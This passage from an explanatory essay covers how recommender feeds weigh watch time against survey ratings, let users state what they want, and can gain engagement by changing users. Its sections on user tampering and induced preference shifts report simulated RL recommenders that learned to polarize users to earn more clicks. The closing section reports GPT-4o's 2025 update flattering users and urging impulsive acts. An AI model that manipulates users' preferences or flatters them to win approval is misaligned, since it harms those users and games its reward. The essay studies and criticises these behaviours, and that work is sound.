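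A dislike predictor can also help without entering the ranking score. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes how YouTube's engineers added predictions of likes, dislikes, subscriptions and continued viewing to the model that chooses what to suggest beside a video. They used these four predictions only in training. To make them, the shared part of the network had to learn to distinguish videos people dislike from videos they enjoy, which improved the predictions that do enter the score.

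### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform without enough survey answers could try to infer what people value from everything they do. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to do this and tried it on notifications recommending tweets to millions of Twitter users. They treat whether a user valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and her behaviour as evidence about it. They choose one behaviour they trust, called the anchor, and use it to work out what the others indicate about value. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody does this on a notification she values.

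As an invented example, suppose users receive 10,000 notifications and value half of them. They press "See less often" on 200. All 200 must be among the 5,000 they didn't value, so they press the button on 4% of unvalued notifications. They also click on 1,000 of the 10,000 notifications to read the tweet, and press the button on 50 of those 1,000, or 5%.

If people were equally likely to press the button on any notification they didn't value, the unvalued share of clicked notifications would be 5/4, or 125%, and the chance that someone valued a notification she clicked on would be −25%. The simplest version of the model produced negative probabilities for almost every behaviour. It fails because people often click on something to find out what it is, and only then decide they want less of it.

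The model therefore needs a separate estimate of how often people press the button after clicking on something they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt got this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed nobody valued. Suppose people clicked on 7% of those. At that rate, they would have clicked on about 350 of the 5,000 unvalued notifications in the main sample, so 35% of the 1,000 clicked notifications were unvalued and 65% were valued. The 50 presses are 14% of the 350, which is the estimate the model needs. Suppose also that when people clicked on a notification and replied to the tweet, they pressed the button only 1% of the time. Dividing 1% by 14% shows that about 7% of these notifications were unvalued, so a notification that got a reply had a 93% chance of being valued.

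These percentages are close to what the full model found on Twitter.

| Behaviour | Chance of value if clicking doesn't affect use of the button | Chance of value in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0% | 0% |
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

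The full model can also learn that the same behaviour means different things in different situations. If someone opened Twitter from a notification on her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the chance that she valued the notification was 91%. If she was already in the app when she clicked on it and then stayed a long time, the chance was only 64%, because she might have stayed anyway. A weighted sum of behaviours can't make this distinction unless an engineer thinks to add it.

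The method requires that use of the anchor depends on value, whatever else the user has done, and that no other behaviour depends on the anchor. A button that removes the notification, and that people press last, roughly satisfies the second condition. The method also requires that, once a user has pressed the button, knowing whether she had clicked the notification first gives no further information about whether she valued it. This holds if users only press the button on notifications they don't value.

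But a press may not always mean that, since someone who wants fewer notifications in general may press the button on a good one. The 93% figure for replies has a more serious problem and is probably too high. Milli, Belli and Hardt give an angry reply as an example of engagement without value, but a person who is busy arguing may not bother to press "See less often", and the model would count the lack of a press as evidence that she valued the tweet.

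The results also depend on the assumption that random notifications have no value. In the invented example, if people valued a fifth of the random notifications, the chance of value after a click would rise from 65% to 75%. And if Twitter had chosen its other notifications to attract clicks, people would click on those more often than on random ones, even without valuing them more. The method would then count the extra clicks as value, which is the mistake it was meant to avoid. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge this and call the step a rough heuristic.

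The researchers judged the model by whether its results looked sensible, for example whether a reply implied more value than a click. This is weak support, because they had already changed the model when earlier versions gave results that didn't look sensible. They recommend comparing the model's inferences with survey answers, which would be a better test, but they did not do this. Asking a few thousand people whether they valued a tweet they had replied to would show whether the true figure is near 93% or nearer 60%.

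### How many minutes a better rating is worth

Once a platform can predict both watch time and ratings, it has to decide how to trade one against the other. Suppose the feed can show a three-minute video with a predicted rating of 2.8 or a one-minute video with a predicted rating of 4.5, and that the user would watch either to the end. The ranking score is

score = minutes + λ × rating

where λ is the number of minutes of watch time that the designer would give up for one more point of rating. The long video scores 3 + 2.8λ and the short one 1 + 4.5λ. They are level when 1.7λ = 2, so the short video comes first if λ is above about 1.18.

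A weak model, with a correlation of 0.2, should usually predict scores near the average, so the two videos might get 3.9 and 4.2 instead. The order then flips only at λ ≈ 6.7. Raising λ just to make the survey matter more would be a mistake, because the small gap correctly reflects how weak the predictions are.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of two items competing for one user's attention. If the items' producers do nothing to influence the result, the best weight on each behaviour is proportional to

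value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

where value-faithfulness is how much more likely the behaviour is on the better item. Suppose this is 0.1 for a click and 0.4 for a favourable survey answer, and that the error variances are 0.01 and 0.16. The weights are then in the ratio 10 to 2.5, so clicks count for four times as much, although the survey is a much better sign of value. If four times as many answers reduced the survey's error variance to 0.04, the two would get equal weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg applied their approach to about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Their weights gave users more value, by their measure, than weights that ignored prediction error, and also reduced misinformation.

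A designer can use this formula to combine several signs of the same thing, but not to decide how many minutes a better rating is worth, since that depends on whether minutes are good for the user at all. If minutes matter only because they predict value, the designer can ask people which of two sessions they would rather have had and choose the λ that best matches their answers. If minutes matter because they bring in advertising revenue, λ represents how much revenue the company considers its users' satisfaction to be worth, and the company should disclose that.

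Another way to choose λ is to set a floor on watch time. Suppose λ = 0 gives sessions of 30 minutes with an average rating of 3.6, λ = 1 gives 29.5 minutes and 3.8, and λ = 2 gives 28 minutes and 3.9. A company willing to lose at most 2% of watch time would choose λ = 1. Wu and colleagues used this approach at YouTube, maximizing long-term satisfaction while keeping secondary objectives above set levels and adjusting the weights automatically. One change to the model moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before they introduced the approach and by 1.46% afterwards. Floors are easier to discuss than weights, but someone still has to justify them, and Wu and colleagues tuned theirs through live experiments.

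The form of the score can matter as much as λ. With a sum, every video earns its rating bonus whatever its length. Three one-minute videos rated 2 earn 3 + 6λ, more than a single three-minute video rated 4.5, which earns 3 + 4.5λ. The designer could multiply instead:

score = minutes × (rating − neutral rating)

If 3 is neutral, the long video in the first example scores −0.6 and the short one 1.5. The long video ranks first if the neutral rating is below 1.95. The designer no longer has to choose λ, but has to decide which rating means that a minute of watching was no better than what the user would otherwise have done. YouTube makes a cruder version of this choice with "valued watchtime", which counts a minute fully if the viewer gives the video four stars and not at all if she gives it three.

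Wu and colleagues' system credits a video only with the satisfaction it adds beyond what the user would be expected to get from YouTube if she left the page without choosing anything. Removing this comparison raised satisfaction from that page by 0.2% but lowered their main measure of satisfaction across YouTube by 0.46%. The comparison counts only satisfaction from YouTube, so the system gives no credit for what she might gain by leaving the platform, such as sleep.

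### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

Facebook designed its "meaningful social interactions" score to favour exchanges between people, especially friends and family. It increased the weight of comments and other active responses, on the theory that they indicated such exchanges. But people also comment when they are furious, and the score did not distinguish a warm exchange from a quarrel.

Facebook's weights on emoji reactions had the same weakness. When Facebook introduced the reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of an ordinary like. On likes and reactions alone, a post with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of an angry reaction would score 0.13, while a post with only a 10% chance of a like would score 0.10. According to Milli, Pierson and Garg, internal research found that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

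Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that its 2018 change was helping divisive content spread and so encouraging people to make more of it. According to leaked company documents, political parties in Europe felt that the change had forced them to be more negative, and that this had pushed them towards more extreme policies. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher based on how likely people were to comment on them or share them.

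In 2018 Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to find out whether the change had made users better off. It compared users who had the new ranking with a group it had kept on the old one for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general wellbeing. In a separate holdout test that year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

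The wellbeing result is more informative than most null results. If Facebook had put half of the 100,000 people in the holdout, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD. With only 10,000 in the holdout, it would have had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. Both effects are well below the 0.06 SD improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. So the change probably had little effect on the average user's wellbeing through the posts it selected for her. But the survey could not detect the harm that Peretti and the parties described, because people in the holdout also saw the angrier posts that publishers had learned to write.

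### When creators aim for the survey

Ranking by survey answers gives creators a new metric to manipulate. It is harder to manipulate than clicks because creators can't choose who gets the survey. But they can ask viewers to give five stars if a survey appears, or put the best moment of a video just before one is likely to appear. They can also raise a video's predicted rating without changing anyone's answer. If the model has learned that people who share a video usually rate it highly, persuading viewers to share will raise the prediction.

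In the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, producers' tricks to rank higher don't hurt the user. Both producers put in the same effort, so the order of their items stays the same and only the producers lose, because they spend time on the tricks. This result assumes that the tricks leave the content as valuable as before. A designer shouldn't rely on this result, because European parties that wrote angrier posts changed what people read.

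A team can look for manipulation by continuing to survey a random sample after launch and keeping those answers out of the training data. It should compare predicted and actual ratings for the videos that now rank highest, since creators will copy those. If the model predicts 4.5 for these videos and viewers give them 4.1, while its predictions for other videos remain accurate, creators may have found a way to raise the prediction without pleasing viewers.

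## Letting users tell the feed what they are after

A rating, even an honest one, covers only one video, but a company can also ask a user what she wants from the whole feed, such as local news, fewer arguments or help with learning to bake. She may want something she has never clicked on, which her past behaviour won't reveal. She may also have clicked for reasons other than wanting more of the same. In *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), one Bluesky user explained that a like didn't mean "show me more", and another followed fellow academics partly out of duty. Asking also largely avoids the charge of paternalism.

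Few people use the controls, which limits this approach. On most platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, at most a few percent of users adjusted their ranking in any way other than following accounts. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them, but participation can remain low even after such an increase.

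Low use of feed controls doesn't prove that people are satisfied with their feeds, because people who learn that a button does little will stop pressing it. Some of the Bluesky users had pressed "show less" on various platforms and kept seeing the same things, and one had muted 30 keywords without getting rid of politics.

### Reading a setting as a preference

Meta once let users hide the number of likes on posts. According to a 2021 internal document, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against the company, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

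If everyone had a firm preference and acted on it, the two figures would be the same. Suppose instead that some people will change the setting to hide the counts, some will change it to show them, and the rest will keep the default. If the two groups of users were otherwise alike, these shares are 0.72%, 65% and about 34%. The proportion who prefer hidden counts could then be anywhere from 0.72% to 35%. A company could claim that almost nobody wants hidden counts or that a third of users do, depending on which figure it cited.

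A setting that someone has changed is therefore much better evidence of what they want than one they have left alone. The 65% who brought the counts back evidently wanted to see them, whether or not it did them good. For the 34%, Meta's default decided whether they saw the counts, so the company should be able to defend that default by its own standard of welfare. The stakes may have been low in this case, since an internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

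In June 2026 Instagram let people adjust the topics in their main feed, but *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that they could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month it was testing shortcuts for making such changes while browsing, according to *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (Mangalam, 2026). In December it gave US teenagers a way to opt out of the algorithm, which *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes as the first part of a legal settlement. If teenagers treat this setting as people treated the one for like counts, far fewer will end up without the algorithm than if it were off by default.

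### Describing a feed in words

Older tools made people translate their wishes into keywords, lists and rules. A language model, a program trained on text that can follow written instructions, can do much of this work. El Malki and colleagues built a system called Bonsai that creates a Bluesky feed in four steps:

1. The user describes the feed she wants, and a language model suggests sources and a list of things to include or limit, which she can edit.
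2. The system collects recent posts from those sources.
3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her list. It gives 8 or more to posts she strongly prefers and 0 to posts she never wants to see, which the system removes.
4. The system orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions she chooses.

Written requests seem to help people express their preferences without much extra effort. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), people looking for films rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 when they could write requests and 3.2 when they could not. They reported about the same effort either way (3.6 and 3.4).

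Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a language model differently. They gave users of X a slider for each of 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. The model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the system computed

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the post's rating on a value and w is the user's slider setting for it, from −1 to 1. If someone sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the rest to zero, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 3. One rated 1 for caring and 6 for achievement scores −2.

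Two more studies help people work out what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot interview people about a feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they liked in a post. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) put short questions into YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos, while people scrolled.

| Study | Sample and length | Compared with | Main result |
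|---|---|---|---|
| El Malki and colleagues | 15 people, median 11 days | No control group | 70% of sampled posts fitted the user's description |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, sliders | 250 people, one session | X's own order | People picked out the feed they had designed 63.4% of the time |
| Popowski and colleagues | 400 people, one session; about half had the interview | A feed built from the user's own short description | People approved of 56% of posts, against 50% |
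| Barua and colleagues | 15 people, up to five half-hour sessions in 10 days | The same kind of requests, made on a separate page without prompts | 49.3% of videos matched a request, against 20.3% |

### Whether people get what they describe

In the Bonsai study, seven annotators judged 420 posts against users' written instructions. They rated 70% as relevant and thought 7% should have been excluded. This shows that a language model can follow such instructions fairly well, but not that the users liked the posts.

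Popowski and colleagues measured whether people liked the resulting feeds. Each participant described a feed, then either was interviewed by a chatbot or wrote a second description with fuller guidance, and rated the top 20 posts from both feeds. The interview raised approval by 6 percentage points, or about one post in 20, and cut disapproval from 28% to 22%. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and the rest were neutral. Fuller written guidance made no significant difference, so people seem to need questions about their particular request. For example, one participant asked for news about "my community" but specified northeast Ohio only when the chatbot asked.

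Too much detail about what a user wants can also make a feed worse. Some people found the interview feed repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts because the extra requirements diluted the main one. The system chose from at most 20,000 posts, so a larger pool might reduce this problem. Participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

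The value sliders had a less certain effect. In an earlier experiment with 141 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked posts by a single value that mattered to the participant, who then picked out the resulting feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With sliders, people picked out their feed 72.6% of the time if they changed one slider and 61.5% if they changed more, or 63.4% overall. If people either recognized their feed or guessed, they recognized it only about 27% of the time.

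Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the order they created had almost no relation to X's. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.06. This means the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The result is consistent with this, but a random order would also have a τ near zero. The sliders also ignore a post's topic, its author and how well it is written, so people could endorse every slider setting and still find the feed dull. The researchers asked participants whether they could recognize the feed but didn't ask whether they preferred it.

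None of the four studies tested whether people prefer a feed built from their stated aims over the engagement-ranked feed they would otherwise use. The 56% approval rate, for example, is an improvement on the same people's first attempt at describing a feed.

### After the first session

Bonsai's 15 users fell into three groups. Four kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made small changes and stopped once the feed was good enough. The first feed disappointed the other six, who either gave up on it or built another. One went back to the ordinary feed of followed accounts, because most of the posts worth engaging with came from there anyway. All but one of the users were academics, and all regularly used a network known for custom feeds, so most people would probably put in less effort.

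Barua and colleagues tested whether prompts help. Both groups could ask to see more of something or to avoid it. A browser extension called Compass also prompted eight people about videos that might match a request and suggested new requests, for instance after someone disliked a video. When too few matching videos appeared, Compass searched for some and played and liked them in a background tab so that YouTube would recommend more. It could also insert videos directly. The other seven had to open a separate page to change a request or repeat the background search.

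Both groups made about the same number of requests, but the Compass users refined theirs an average of 11.5 times each, while the comparison group made one refinement in total. One member of that group forgot the system existed. People therefore seem willing to state an aim but rarely return to it unless something in the feed reminds them.

Users don't need to answer most of the reminder prompts. Compass users swiped past 72.3% of the 506 prompts and gave usable feedback on 16.4%. They gave feedback on about a third of the prompts where the system had low confidence in its judgment of whether a video matched, compared with 9% where it had high confidence, so a designer can save most prompts for the uncertain cases.

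Nobody knows whether these aims would last for months. No one used Bonsai for more than 25 days, and Barua and colleagues paid people $80 to take part. The comparison group's feeds were catching up by about 6 percentage points per session, so a longer study might have found a smaller advantage for Compass.

### Whether people watch what they asked for

Compass users spent roughly 1.5 times as long on a video they had requested as on any other, which suggests they wanted what they had asked for. Requested content made up 49.3% of the videos they saw and 58.7% of their viewing time. In the comparison group, the shares were 20.3% and 21.0%, so people there spent about the same time on both kinds of video. These ratios are approximate because they come from group averages and a classifier that sometimes mislabelled videos.

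Most of the difference in viewing time came from what the feed contained. If Compass users had spent equal time on every video, requested content would still have filled 49.3% of their viewing. People may watch much of what a feed shows them, whether or not they asked for it. If so, a feed could follow people's aims without relying on their willpower. But the study doesn't separate the effect of prompting users to reflect from that of the automatic searches and inserted videos, which might have done as much on their own.

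The study also can't show whether people would return to such a feed or feel better for it, because the researchers set the length of the sessions. Compass users felt more in control and gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference in ratings wasn't statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the ratings don't differ, because by the 16/d² rule, a comparison of seven or eight people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 SD or more.

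### Aims that people don't hold to

People may ask for a feed that suits the person they would like to be, and the value sliders seem vulnerable to this. People's settings mostly promoted posts about caring for others and openness to change, while X's own ranking most favored pleasure and novelty. The settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's answers to a questionnaire about their values. But people had filled in the questionnaire shortly before, and both measures rely on how they describe themselves, so the agreement doesn't show that they would choose such a feed when tired in the evening.

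The requests in the Compass study look much less like ideals. Many of the 154 were for football, video games, cooking and comedy, and others were to avoid low-quality or AI-generated videos. People often wrote them in response to whatever had just appeared on the screen. This makes them more believable as real tastes but less useful as reflective preferences. Few concerned variety, pace or compulsive use, so a user who gets all the Minecraft videos she asked for may still stay up too late watching them.

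People can also leave out things they do want. One Bonsai user wanted fewer posts about a political conflict, for mental health reasons, but felt it was wrong to write that down when others had to live through the conflict. A participant in *CTRL-Rec* deliberately kept a request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for. Some aims take shape only during the conversation. Popowski and colleagues saw people adopt the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. People who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings than other participants did, even to posts based on their first description, perhaps because they had become more exacting.

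A company could find out which aims people hold to by giving them the feed they described and later varying the default. Suppose that after a month, half of the users keep the new feed unless they switch back, and the other half return to the old feed unless they choose the new one. If 70% of the first group stay and 25% of the second group switch, at least 25% want the new feed enough to act, 30% reject it, and the remaining 45% keep whichever feed is the default. The company should offer the choice at a quiet moment, not in the middle of a session. Some of those who switch back, like the nurse who asked for documentaries, may have found that they had chosen the wrong aim.

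## Checking whether the system gains by changing the user

Someone who asks her feed for more Minecraft videos is describing her current tastes, which the feed may have helped form. Minutes watched, return visits and survey answers all depend on how she responds, so a system can improve these metrics either by finding posts that suit her better or by changing her so that she responds more to the posts it already has.

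### Thirty days under two policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing what to show next. Suppose policy X shows a user the gardening videos she already likes, and she watches for 10 minutes a day. Policy Y shows her videos about a planning dispute in her town. She watches these for 6 minutes a day for the first five days, but by then she has taken a side, and she watches for 14 minutes a day afterward.

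| Days counted | Minutes under X | Minutes under Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 70 | 58 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 140 | 156 |
| 30 | 300 | 380 |

A system that ranks by what she will watch today chooses X, and one that maximizes her total minutes over 30 days chooses Y. Only steep discounting of later minutes would change the second system's choice. It still chooses Y when each day counts for 88% as much as the day before. Nobody has to program this system to change her interests, because changing them increases the total it maximizes.

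A feed without a long-horizon learner can produce the same result. A team that tests both policies for two weeks will launch Y, which has 11% more watch time. Long tests protect users from clickbait because its harmful effects appear late, but they also favour policies whose gains appear late because they come from changing people.

Y isn't necessarily bad for her. If Y had filled the five days with beginners' botany lessons, she might be grateful for a new interest, and the number of minutes could be the same.

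### Defining user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a system that manipulates people's opinions through its recommendations to increase long-term engagement. They separate the opportunity from its use:

- User tampering is *learnable* if recommendations can change a user's preferences and some such change would raise the expected reward.
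- A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

If the user's tastes were fixed, Y would earn 6 minutes a day for 30 days, or 180 minutes in total, and training would produce X. A system that chooses Y therefore exploits user tampering. A system that chooses the botany lessons does too, so the definition identifies influence but not harm.

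A system can gain by changing the user without representing anyone's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Preferences affect clicks without appearing in the data, but a system can still learn which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

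Researchers had already studied reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it. In user tampering, the system leaves that function alone and changes the user instead. Some remedies for reward tampering therefore don't work for user tampering. They require that the system's next observation not depend on the hidden quantity it might tamper with. In a feed, that quantity is the user's preferences. Clicks depend on those preferences, so the system could not observe clicks and would have nothing to learn from. Another remedy would score recommendations by a model of the user's preferences made at the start. That removes the incentive to change the user, but if she became interested in politics on her own, her feed would keep serving her old tastes.

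Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed to see whether a standard algorithm would exploit the opportunity. The feed recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance.

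The algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 15 left-wing articles still to come, showing it increases total expected clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 2 percentage points. The algorithm did not use this strategy on centrists, since nothing it showed them changed their tastes.

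A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Yet training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions. So the simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not that real feeds can shift people's opinions this easily.

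### Estimating and penalizing a shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a policy before launch:

1. Train a model on past sessions to infer each user's current tastes from her choices and to predict how those tastes will change.
2. Use the model to simulate users under the new policy.
3. Compare their predicted tastes with a baseline that seems safe.
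4. Penalize the policy for moving people away from that baseline.

They suggest two baselines. One is the tastes the user started with. The other is the tastes she would have developed if the feed had shown her posts at random, which is meant to approximate life without a recommender. The system then maximizes

engagement by her tastes at the time + ν₁ × engagement by her starting tastes + ν₂ × engagement by her random-feed tastes

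where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the gardener's tastes would have stayed the same under a random feed. X scores 300 on each of the three terms, for a total of 900. Y scores 380 on the first term but only 180 on each of the others, for a total of 740, so X scores higher. Now suppose a local vote was coming, and she would have become just as interested in the dispute anyway. Y's third term rises to 380 and its total to 940, so Y scores higher. The second baseline allows for changes that would have happened without the system.

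Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. The table shows the average engagement over a session of ten steps, in arbitrary units.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
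| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that suited its recommendations. Judged by users' original tastes, those recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-horizon system shifted users the same way, though less far, so ranking by immediate clicks only partly protects against this. The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, but it still came within 8% of the unpenalized short-horizon system, which is closer to how most feeds work now.

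These results come from systems trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how users' tastes changed. When Carroll and colleagues had to estimate those changes from past sessions, the penalized system still scored much better, but the estimates overstated the unpenalized system's sum, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company using this method could therefore rank its policies correctly and still underestimate how much the worst one changes people.

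Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a system would gain by changing users' tastes, because they made people with certain tastes more predictable. They acknowledge that real preferences are more complicated, and that the method needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it would count a user's growing love of botany against a feed unless a random feed would also have produced it.

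A platform can check for a shift more directly with a randomized test. At the end of the month, it could show people from both groups the same random sample of posts for a few minutes. If people who had policy Y now watch far more about planning disputes than the other group, their tastes have changed. If the groups respond similarly, Y's extra minutes probably came from better choices of posts.

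### Which self should judge

Measuring a shift in a user's tastes doesn't settle whether the shift was good. X is better by the gardener's starting tastes, at 300 minutes to 180. Y is better by her later tastes, at 420 to 300, because its videos would have been worth 14 minutes a day throughout. Her later approval is poor evidence for Y because Y changed her tastes, and her earlier disapproval is poor evidence against it if she didn't yet know what she would come to enjoy.

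*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem. A standard reinforcement learning model has one fixed reward function. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, all of which the system can influence. Evaluating each step then requires choosing a θ, and the model doesn't determine which one to use. Existing methods make this choice implicitly, and the paper shows that they can reward questionable kinds of influence as a result.

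A reasonable test is whether she would have agreed to the change beforehand if someone had described it to her, and whether she still endorses it after learning how it came about. Botany lessons would probably pass both parts. A feed that drew her into the dispute by showing her the most insulting posts from the other side might fail both. A platform could apply part of this test by telling users when their feed has changed a lot, for instance from gardening to local politics since March, and offering to change it back. When the two answers conflict, the designer has to use the standard of welfare the team chose at the start.

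### The sleep reminder that kept people up

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how hard it is to tell whether a system has changed its users or learned about them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

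The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. For these users, it added a small bonus to the reminder videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed the bonus once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed. Everyone else kept the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group. At least one reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group.

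| Outcome | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still up by 3.6% to 6.9% |
| Total use | +2.18% | Up by 0.8% to 1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

People who never opened the app at night during the campaign used it equally in both groups, as expected, because the bonus could not reach them.

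Most of the treatment group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing one because of the bonus raised night use by 93%. That is a large effect for one short clip among the roughly 400 videos a day in an average feed, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But the platform trains its system on everyone's data, so the control group's feeds may have changed too, which would make the measured difference too small.

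#### A corrected estimate

Luo and colleagues think the system's estimates of how much some users liked celebrity content were too low. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct those estimates. The campaign made it show them more. They watched, the system updated its estimates, and their feeds suited them better even after the bonus had ended.

Changes in the feed support this account. Recommendations shifted toward games, anime and sports, which celebrity fans also tend to watch, and away from books and current affairs. In general, the more closely a category was associated with celebrity content, the more its share grew. People also watched a larger fraction of what the feed offered in almost every category. This increase wasn't concentrated in categories related to celebrities, as it should have been if the reminders had simply worked as advertisements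 for them. The lack of any effect on live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, suggests that people hadn't just become more attached to the app.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The feed's mixture changed very little. Games gained the most, rising from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%, and celebrity entertainment gained less. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the extra use to better choices of videos within each category, but they infer this from what people watched. They also report that the share of celebrity content rose most among people who had seen a moderate amount of it, as their account predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

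#### A defeated wellbeing measure

In the same events, the recommender also seems to have turned a safeguard into its opposite. The platform meant the videos as advice to stop. Someone who watched one to the end because it made her think about going to bed produced the same data as someone who liked the singer. The system's score rewarded predicted viewing, likes and shares, so either response could only lead it to show her more.

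Both accounts can be true. The system may now estimate more accurately what she will watch at two in the morning, which is her decision utility. Whether she is better off watching it depends on what she wants on reflection and how she feels the next day. Luo and colleagues measured neither sleep nor wellbeing, and they say the effect on users' welfare remains an open question. They recommend such campaigns for discovering hidden tastes, but acknowledge that this is in tension with the campaigns' purpose.

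The experiment also can't show whether the users' tastes changed. Showing both groups the same random videos a week after the campaign would have helped. If the treatment group then showed more interest in celebrities, that would suggest the reminders had changed their tastes, while equal interest would suggest the system had learned something already true of them.

A platform that wants people to sleep could put the reminder in a message outside the feed and exclude the rest of that night's viewing from the training data. Researchers could test Luo and colleagues' explanation by adding a third random group, who would see the reminder in the feed but whose responses the system would ignore. If the explanation is right, this group's night use should return to normal soon after the campaign.

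### Approval as a reward for chat assistants

A feed can influence people only through posts that someone else has written. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to affect how a user responds. Developers use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's language model produce more of the replies that people rate highly. The ratings come from paid reviewers and from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

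In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

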